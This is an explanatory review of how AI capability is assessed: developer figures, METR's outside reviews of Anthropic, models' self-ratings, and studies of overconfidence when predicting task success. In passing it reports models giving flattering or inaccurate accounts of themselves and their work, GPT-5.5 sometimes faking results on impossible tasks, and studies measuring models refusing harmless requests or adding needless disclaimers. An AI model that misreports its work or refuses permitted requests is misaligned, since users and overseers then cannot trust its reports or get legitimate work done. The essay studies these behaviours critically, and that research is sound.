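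OpenAI's figures also don't show how much faster its research as a whole is moving. If computing power or decisions by senior researchers are the bottleneck, agents can complete twice as many tasks while overall progress barely changes. OpenAI warned in September that the pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity. The company also chose the measures and produced the figures itself.

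In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to a faster launch schedule (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). But a faster schedule is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI rather than more computing power or staff.

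### Outside checks

An outside review is less independent when it relies on the developer's own evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic correctly cited METR's findings as consistent with its own low-risk judgement, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate sets of measurements would provide.

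METR's later study of acceleration was much more extensive. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They also examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, and METR says that evidence often had several plausible readings.

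The rules for publishing METR's reviews have improved somewhat. Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review, although it did not do so or redact anything. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them. For its summaries in system cards, METR writes the first draft, Anthropic can edit the text, and METR signs off on the final version.

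Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an external review of the August Risk Report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Reviewers also depend on the company to volunteer inconvenient details. METR learned of the miscounted answer in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence, and no one could have found it from the published report alone.

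## What happens when models rate their own general abilities

Asking a model to rate itself takes a few seconds, while an outside review of a developer's claims can take weeks. But a model asked a broad question such as "What level are you?" has no particular task to consider, so it has to sum up all its abilities in one number.

### Thirty-seven votes on one scale

Opper asked 50 models its question about the 0-to-5 scale, and 37 chose a level. Sixteen chose Level 4 (at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults) and sixteen chose Level 3 (at least the 90th percentile). Four chose Level 2, one (DeepSeek V3.2) chose Level 1, and none chose Level 5.

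The votes bear little relation to how capable the models are. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, rated itself Level 4, while the much later GPT-4o rated itself Level 2 and GPT-5.5 rated itself Level 3. Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT at Level 1, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating was probably about three levels too high.

The poll also includes four pairs of models in which one developer offers a smaller and a larger version of the same generation:

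| Smaller model | Level chosen | Larger model | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | GPT-5.4 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 4 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 |

The larger version is normally the more capable one, but in none of these pairs did it rate itself higher.

Test scores don't explain the votes either. Llama 4 Maverick scored 67.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, in Epoch AI's run, and GPT-5.5 scored 93.5% in Artificial Analysis's, yet both chose Level 3. Grok 4 scored 87.0% and chose Level 4. One level can include models with quite different scores, but it is hard to see why Grok 4 should be a level above GPT-5.5, which scored higher.

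Most of the models' explanations list writing, coding and broad knowledge as strengths, and factual errors and a lack of deep expertise as weaknesses, but the models differ in how they turn this list into a level. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged across domains and chose Level 3, while Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for a "balanced median" and chose Level 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose Level 4, reasoning partly that few people who reach the 99th percentile in one field also reach it in twenty others. DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned its lack of consciousness in choosing Level 1, although Morris and colleagues had deliberately left consciousness out of the levels that the question was based on. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how to combine abilities, which the question didn't specify.

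Some of the weaknesses that models list are real. Claude Opus 4.8 listed a lack of genuine long-term memory, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. But most language models have this weakness, so Opus 4.8 could have learned about it from text about other models.

This was an informal poll on a company's website. Opper doesn't explain the 13 missing votes, and it shows only one answer from each model, so a second run could give different results. GPT-5.4 Mini answered an English question in Spanish, and Mistral Large 3's entire explanation was the letter "D". The poll is enough to show that the level a model chooses is a poor guide to its ability, but not whether models overrate themselves on average, because nobody has measured their true levels.

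### Where a self-description comes from

A language model learns mostly from text written before it existed, so the descriptions of language models in that text are of older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro justified Level 3 with the exam results of "large language models similar to me", including a 90th-percentile score on the American bar exam. OpenAI reported such a score for GPT-4 in 2023. Grok 4.3 likewise based its vote on what "current LLMs" (large language models) can do. A self-rating based on the typical model will be too high for a weak model and too low for a strong one.

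A developer or website can also put instructions before the user's question, for example to tell the model its name and which tools it has. Without them, a model may not know what harness it is running in. Kimi K2.5 chose Level 2 partly because it "cannot actually execute tasks". That may be true in a plain chat window, but it would be false if someone connected it to software that let it run code.

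Developers also train models to describe themselves in particular ways. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a psychological questionnaire with ten statements about coping with problems, each rated from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true). The ten models' ratings for usually finding several solutions to a problem totaled between 34 and 37 out of 40. Their ratings for getting what one wants despite opposition totaled only 11 or 12, where the minimum was 10. Both statements are about solving problems, but the second sounds alarming coming from an AI, and the models probably rejected it because of this training.

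In *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026) got models to claim to be AGI by fine-tuning them (training them further) on data that included 600 questions and answers about the models' identity.

It is less clear how much a model can draw on information about its own internal states. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, finds that recent leading models can assess their confidence in their knowledge and act on it. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) finds that models are not consistently better than other models at predicting whether their own answers are correct. Both findings concern particular questions. A model might have some internal signal that it doesn't know a country's capital, but to rate itself on "non-physical tasks", it would have to combine a very large number of such signals from tasks it isn't doing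 at the time.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the best evidence that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic. Blandfort and Pawar asked nine models, three of them at two reasoning settings, to predict their own results on nine evaluations, such as how often they would lie under pressure, and then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". When the models could see the exact test items, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their own behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Their predictions about AI agents in general matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves matched it better, at 0.35.

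Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. Without seeing the test items, the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on knowledge questions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that the usual training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies.

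### Why consistent answers can be wrong

Accurate self-ratings require some consistency, since random answers can't be accurate, but consistency alone is no evidence of accuracy. A model that has learned to call itself an expert may do so every time someone asks, regardless of its abilities.

The models in Jackson and colleagues' study rated themselves very consistently. Each filled in the questionnaire three times in each of four conditions: with no task beforehand, after three mathematics questions, after three common-sense questions, and after three summaries. In 95% of cases, a model gave a statement the same rating all three times. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that models' self-ratings stayed stable when words replaced the numbers on the scale.

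But changing the conversation could change the scores a lot. Qwen3-30B gave itself 10 out of 40, the lowest possible total, when it had done no task, and 30 after the mathematics questions, close to the human average of about 29.6. With no task, it had rejected the idea that a program makes an "effort", so its score of 10 reflected how it interpreted the statements more than what it could do. Gemma 3 27B lowered its total from 21 to 10 after the researchers asked three times whether it was sure.

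The scores didn't track performance either. Grok 4 gave itself 31 in every condition but left important details out of its summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave itself only 18 each time but answered all the mathematics and common-sense questions correctly. This is a weak test of accuracy, because the other nine models also answered those questions correctly, and six of the nine tasks didn't distinguish between the models.

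Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, ran a much larger test. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, which may not suit machines. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. The answers revealed five traits. Answers to items about the same trait were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

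Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies for the same five traits, and three language models acted as judges and rated all of them. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Trait | Self-reports and people's ratings | AI judges' and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
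| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The second column of figures shows that people and AI judges could see real differences between the models, but the models' self-descriptions barely matched those differences. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. Noise in the human ratings limited how high the correlations could go, but the limit was between 0.55 and 0.78, far above 0.09. Verbosity is a possible exception, though with only 25 models even a correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance, and models that called themselves verbose hardly wrote more words.

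Some items asked the models directly about a tendency, and others described a situation with four possible responses. The models ranked in completely different orders on the two kinds of item.

Contreras measured behavioural traits, not capability, so 0.09 doesn't estimate how accurately models rate their own abilities. They might do better on abilities than on traits, because a lot of published text discusses which tasks language models do badly. But a self-rating of ability could still pass the same internal consistency checks and be wrong. Anyone who checked it only by asking other models could also mistake a shared misconception for confirmation. For the trait of responsiveness, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

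Models' answers to narrower questions seem to predict their behavior better, at least within a single conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for specific tasks, such as turning over cards carefully in a gambling game, then had them do the tasks. On three of the four tasks, the average correlation between answers and behavior was 0.40 across different settings of the same model, similar to what studies of people find. Ratings of broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, the link with specific intentions disappeared for most models, so much of it may have come from models acting in line with answers they could still see. That wouldn't help much with ability, because a model that has called itself cautious can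 then play cautiously, but one that has called itself an expert mathematician may still be unable to prove a theorem.

### Ranking one's own abilities

A model that couldn't give its overall level might still know which subjects it is best at. One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations tested this with the 57 subjects of MMLU. They measured each model's accuracy on 20 questions per subject, then compared several ways of predicting its scores on 23 subjects that they had set aside:

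| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual scores |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.10 |
| Its choice of the better subject from each pair | 0.29 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
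| Other models' actual scores | 0.83 |

The last row shows that different models mostly score low on the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in scores was specific to the individual model. A model could therefore have ranked its subjects well using only general knowledge of which subjects are hard for language models. The correlation was only 0.06, so the models failed even at this easier task. Some of them may have predicted nearly the same score for every subject, which would also produce a low correlation. Either way, the scores of similar models are a much better guide to a new model's strong subjects than its own predictions.

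Results are more encouraging when researchers calculate a model's confidence instead of asking for it. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) gave three small Qwen models multiple-choice questions from seven tests, on areas such as science, common sense and reading. For each question, they calculated the model's confidence in its preferred answer from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They then ranked the seven tests by each model's average confidence and by its accuracy, and compared the two rankings.

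| Model | Rank correlation | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Average error from 16 marked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 32.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 23.5 points | 7.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.86 | 5.9 points | 7.1 points |

The rank correlation comes from the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tests and d is the difference between a test's positions in the two rankings. A model that put all seven tests in the right order, except for swapping two that were two places apart, would have Σd² = 8 and a correlation of 0.86. With only seven tests, a correlation below about 0.79 could easily be chance, so only the newest model's result is statistically significant.

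The number of answer options may also have helped confidence track accuracy. On a test with two options, a model's confidence can't fall below 50%, and guessing gets half the answers right. With four options, both figures are 25%. Confidence and accuracy would therefore tend to rise and fall together across tests even if the model couldn't assess its own abilities.

These models' confidence also came from working through the actual test questions, not from answering a question about themselves. The last column of the table gives a simple alternative, which is to mark 16 of the model's answers and estimate its accuracy from the result. For the two older models, this estimate was far more accurate than their confidence.

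### The Self-Execution Benchmark

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether 15 models could predict their own output. Each model had to predict which words it would associate with a given word, whether it would refuse a request, and which of four exam questions it would find easiest and hardest. Most models scored close to 50%, which the paper treats as chance. OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall, with 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks, averaged 50%, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%.

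The most relevant test uses exam questions, and the larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly by difficulty. The test measures models' knowledge of their own ability less directly than it seems to. A question the model answered correctly counted as easier than one it got wrong, but when it got both right, the one with the shorter answer counted as easier. The four reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly. If their errors were independent, answer length decided about four pairs in five, so the models were mostly predicting how much they would write.

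The 50% baseline is also misleading for the word test. Most of the words in the test had not appeared in the models' own lists, so a model that answered "no" every time would have scored above 50% without any ability to predict its own output. The benchmark is an early sign that self-prediction doesn't automatically improve with general ability, but newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

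### Testing a complete self-rating

No published study seems to have asked models to score themselves on a full capability taxonomy and then tested them on the same abilities. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) did something similar on a smaller scale. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on six statements about what they could do, and these ratings were paired with 930 open-ended questions in the same categories. A second version of the questionnaire changed "can" to "cannot", which would expose a model that agreed with every statement.

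A full study could ask a model what percentage of adults it would outperform on each of the ten abilities in Burnell and colleagues' framework, then test it on all ten. Scores should vary more across these abilities than across MMLU subjects, because abilities can differ as widely as GPT-5's mathematics and memory did. That would give self-ratings more variation to predict. But almost any language model could guess that it is better at mathematics than at remembering what happened last week, so a convincing self-rating would have to predict how the model differs from other models. With only ten abilities per model, the study would need many models to rule out luck. It would also need the human baselines that the framework still lacks.

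## How well models predict their success on particular tasks

A model's prediction about one task is much easier to check than its claim to be at Level 4, because the model can attempt the task and someone can mark the result. Over hundreds of tasks, the results show whether the predictions were too high and whether the model could tell which tasks it would solve.

Researchers ask a model to predict its success either before it attempts a task or after it has produced an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a measure for each case in language models. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, and P(True) is the probability that an answer it has proposed is correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extends P(IK) to P(IS), for "I succeed", which covers tasks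 such as fixing a bug through a long series of edits, commands and tests. Recent studies often just ask the model for a percentage.

### Predicting success on coding problems

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on predictions of this kind. The first used the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a problem and, without solving it, estimated the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". The model then tried to solve the problem in a separate conversation.

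The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the problem in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed. This meant they tested the newer models in a weaker form than many of their users choose.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the problems they went on to solve than to those they failed.

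Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, and discrimination also seemed to improve. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. However, most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

### Deciding which jobs to take

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. It earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result before the next offer.

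There were 512 sequences of offers, one for every possible order of nine solvable or unsolvable problems (2⁹), so half of all the contracts were solvable. A model would break even on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, while a perfect predictor would earn $4.50 per sequence.

Some models learned to decline contracts, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract and saw its profits rise. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to earn roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so general capability didn't guarantee learning. All the models remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after repeated failures.

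The profitable models had become only slightly better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Their profits rose mainly because they became pickier. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance to 80% of the solvable problems and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and an 85% chance to all the rest. If it accepts any contract with a chance above 50%, it accepts them all and breaks even. If it learns to decline those it rates at 85%, its expected profit per contract becomes

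0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

or $1.80 per sequence. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases, and its mean prediction is still 91%. Only the cutoff for accepting has moved.

Barkan and colleagues found that each model applied its cutoff quite consistently, and they describe the decisions as approximately rational given the model's own predictions. They support this by working out a utility function u, which gives the value a model places on having w dollars. At the cutoff p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

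p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Rearranging this shows that the next dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the previous one. That ratio is positive for any cutoff between 0 and 1, so the calculated utility always increases with money. The consistent cutoffs are evidence of orderly decisions, but the utility functions add little to that evidence.

The same calculation suggests that the models were risk-averse. With a cutoff of 80%, they would be valuing a dollar gained only a quarter as much as a dollar lost, which is extreme caution for such small stakes. The models may instead have learned from their failures that when they stated an 80% chance of success, the real chance was closer to 50%, and acted on this without changing the number they stated, which would lead to the same decisions.

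The choice of problems also limits what this experiment shows about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the solvable problems from 271 that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed. A model could have separated them using general information about which problems are hard for language models, without any information specific to itself.

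### Confidence during long tasks

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions improve as it works on a task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a real bug in a software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The experiment included five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models.

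Most of the models' predictions of success didn't improve as they worked on a bug, although the work should have taught them a lot about it. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

Discrimination changed differently in each model family. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC early on. Their confidence then slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting level. For several of them, it recovered when they reviewed their finished work. Most OpenAI models improved gradually, but the final estimate discriminated significantly better than the first in only four of the ten cases. The reasoning models were able to reason this time, but did no better than the others.

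Kaddour and colleagues found a different pattern on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. They had a separate copy of the same model make the estimates, with permission to read the code but not run or change it. They gave it only the task and the existing code before the work began, later the record of the work so far, and finally the completed patch (the proposed change to the code).

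| Average predicted chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After reading the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

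Confidence fell during the work and then jumped when the patch was complete. Opus 4.5 became underconfident, predicting a 17% success rate when the true rate was 27%. Its confidence fell by an average of 46 points on the tasks it solved and 38 points on those it failed, so the drop doesn't suggest that it recognised when it was failing. Its AUROC fell from 0.62 a quarter of the way through to 0.52 at three quarters. Between halfway and three quarters, its average confidence must have passed through 27%, and at that point its predictions would have looked perfectly calibrated on average while being almost useless for choosing between tasks. Gemini's AUROC, by contrast, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 while its confidence fell.

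Seeing the finished patch didn't help much either. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before starting than after reading the patch, although the differences were small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch leads a model to give too little weight to the task's difficulty. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimated chance of success beforehand was 45% because of uncertainty about the exact name the setting needed. After reading a sensible-looking patch, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

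Opus 4.5 solves 27% of these tasks, so predicting 27% every time would give a Brier score of 0.20. The model's own predictions were worse, scoring 0.34 before it started and 0.36 after it read the patch. The other two models' predictions were also worse than constant predictions of their average success rates. Marking a sample of tasks to find the average success rate would therefore have been more useful than taking any of these models' predictions at face value.

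A model might be overconfident because it favours its own work. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which may be because those patches were better, as GPT solved more of the tasks in the main experiment.

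The two studies differ on whether confidence rises or falls during a task. Barkan and colleagues asked a model about its own ongoing work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy to review work that wasn't its own, and the studies also used different tasks and models. In both, the models were overconfident on average before doing much work and after finishing, and changes in their confidence during the task were often poor predictors of the outcome.

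Weaker agents may give no useful warning that they will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that, before training aimed at improving this ability, a model with 7 billion parameters performed close to chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures in three simulated environments.

### Whether stronger models know themselves better

Overconfidence can shrink because a model makes more realistic predictions or because it succeeds more often. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models at working in a computer's command line, with two much smaller models. Each model read a task and predicted its chance of success, and the researchers measured its true success rate over 32 attempts per task. On an easier benchmark of 100 tasks, the results imply the following averages:

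| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, even though it made the highest predictions. Its average prediction was only six percentage points above Qwen's, but its success rate was 31 points higher. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

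The models predicted lower success on harder tasks. On the more difficult Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen's success rate fell by about 20 points and its average prediction by about 17. For the other two models, the drop in predictions also matched most of the drop in success, so overconfidence grew by only two or three points.

A model that solves 95% of a benchmark can't be overconfident by more than five points on it, so a falling overconfidence figure is weak evidence that new models are better at predicting their own success. The Claude trend in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment is more convincing because discrimination seemed to improve as well. But that trend doesn't show up clearly in Kaddour and colleagues' results, where predictions made before starting a task had an AUROC of 0.64 for Opus 4.5 and 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, both with wide margins of error.

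Newer models have been overconfident about finished work too. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models to rebuild programs from scratch, then score the result from 0 to 100 without seeing the tests used to grade it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61%, and both overrated their work by about 20 points. They often gave themselves around 80 even when the work was poor.

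In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, but Claude Opus 5 underrated its own. Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks, so it could have overrated itself by about three points at most, while any estimate in the eighties would have counted as underconfidence. Tests on harder tasks would be needed to tell whether it had become more cautious.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead tested how well GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol predict how long a task will take. They used 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects, and compared each forecast with the time taken in a separate run that had no time limit.

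| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | A factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | A factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | A factor of 3.8 |

Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so the models could tell long tasks from short ones. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had earlier forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every program they had to rebuild. The apparent improvement may be at least partly due to the choice of tasks. The earlier tasks were all of one kind, and it is easier to see that a research project will take longer than an exam question than to see which of two programs will take longer to rebuild.

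The models estimated elapsed time much better after finishing, largely because they could read it off the record. With its normal record, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the error rose to a factor of 5.4, or 1.7 excluding the short exam questions. How accurately a model reports on its own work may therefore depend on what its harness records.

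The main finding from December 2025 has held up well. Models released since then, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in 2026, have still been overconfident about difficult work. These studies don't show whether the same is true of Astra or the latest Claude models, because a time forecast is not a prediction of success.

### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to predict whether its answer is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks in areas such as coding, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10. One was confidence. Three concerned competence: the effort the question took, how well the model understood it, and its ability to answer it. The other three, borrowed from research on human emotion, were pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's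 goals.

Effort and ability often predicted errors better than confidence did. High effort was a warning sign, so the researchers reversed that scale before calculating AUROC. For each model they compared the most predictive rating with confidence. The average AUROC gains were:

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Open models | 0.08 | 0.09 |

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they use whichever of the seven ratings turned out best, and some of that rating's lead will be luck. Confidence was one of the seven, so the gain could never be negative. But effort was the best rating most often, and adding it to confidence improved the prediction of errors more than adding any other single rating. The emotional ratings added almost nothing on their own.

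Asking a model about effort or ability also worked about as well as more elaborate ways of asking about confidence. On a subset of tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89. Its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.88 when it rated each step of its work, and 0.89 when it listed its four best guesses with a confidence for each.

Models' ratings of their own effort predicted success best on reasoning tasks, where prolonged effort can be a sign of trouble. Their ratings of confidence and ability were more often the best predictors for factual recall, where a model may be wrong without any apparent effort. Errors of recall were easier to predict than errors of reasoning, whichever rating the researchers used.

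Confidence and ability ratings were too optimistic for almost every model. Effort ratings were less optimistic, and in several cases their calibration gap (estimated success minus actual accuracy) was negative, which would normally mean underconfidence. But the researchers derived these estimates of success from the effort ratings. They treated an effort rating of 7 out of 10 as a 30% chance of being right, although the model never stated that probability. The negative gaps are therefore weaker evidence of underconfidence than a stated probability, such as Opus 4.5's average prediction of 17% three quarters of the way through its tasks. The AUROC results don't have this problem because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

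The effort ratings may reflect some knowledge specific to the model. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, whereas confidence varied less consistently with size. Effort also helped to predict errors even after the researchers accounted for question and answer length and an outside rating of difficulty. A model that knew only which questions are generally hard would be less likely to produce this pattern. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat it as preliminary evidence and don't claim that the models are introspecting.

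### Acting on a prediction

An accurate prediction is useful to an agent only if it changes what the agent does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether it does by letting six models decline hard questions. In some runs, the model first considered its confidence, the effort required, or both of these along with its ability. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

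| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence first | Considers effort first | Considers all three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
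| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Claude and DeepSeek gained the most, but Claude still got most of its answers wrong at its best setting, so it was still attempting many questions it should have declined. Llama did slightly worse when told to consider effort than when it wasn't told what to consider, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues report improvements across all models.

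The ratings Gemini gave before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it rarely declined those questions. Gemini never got above 0.07 on a score from 0 to 1 that rewards declining the questions a model would have got wrong and answering the rest. Claude reached 0.59 when it considered effort.

These results seem to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models' decisions closely followed their stated chances of success. The format may be one reason. In their experiment, the model acting as a contractor had to write its chance of success immediately before deciding, and the prompt repeatedly stated that failures cost money. An agent in ordinary use may never state its chances as a number.

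In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-5.5, using tasks that no agent could properly complete. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but responded correctly in only 26. A correct response meant formally abandoning the task for the right reason without faking a result. Some of the other 28 cases may have been failures of procedure, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily fake its work knowingly in all of them. Still, a user could not have relied on the agent to stop properly whenever it identified the obstacle.

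### Comparison with people

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested commercially available models on a range of tasks, using a research plan they had fixed in advance. Like people, the models were overconfident on average. They were especially overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

This pattern can arise without any special bias about hard tasks if confidence varies less than accuracy. For example, if a model's confidence is 75% on every question, it will be 35 points overconfident on a test where it gets 40% right and 20 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates, which could reduce this problem, but Barkan and colleagues saw no advantage for reasoning models on long coding tasks.

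Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their own tasks, but they describe two earlier studies that compared models with people. Trent Cash and colleagues tested both on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures, and found that the models usually judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better. Chenjun Xu and colleagues found that question difficulty affected models' calibration less than people's. In both studies, many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

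So overconfidence alone doesn't set models apart from people. Barkan and colleagues suggest a more demanding comparison, with the small share of people who are well calibrated. An employer can also learn over time which employees tend to promise too much, and allow for it. The employer can do the same with a model, but may have to relearn how much to allow whenever a new version changes how often the model succeeds.

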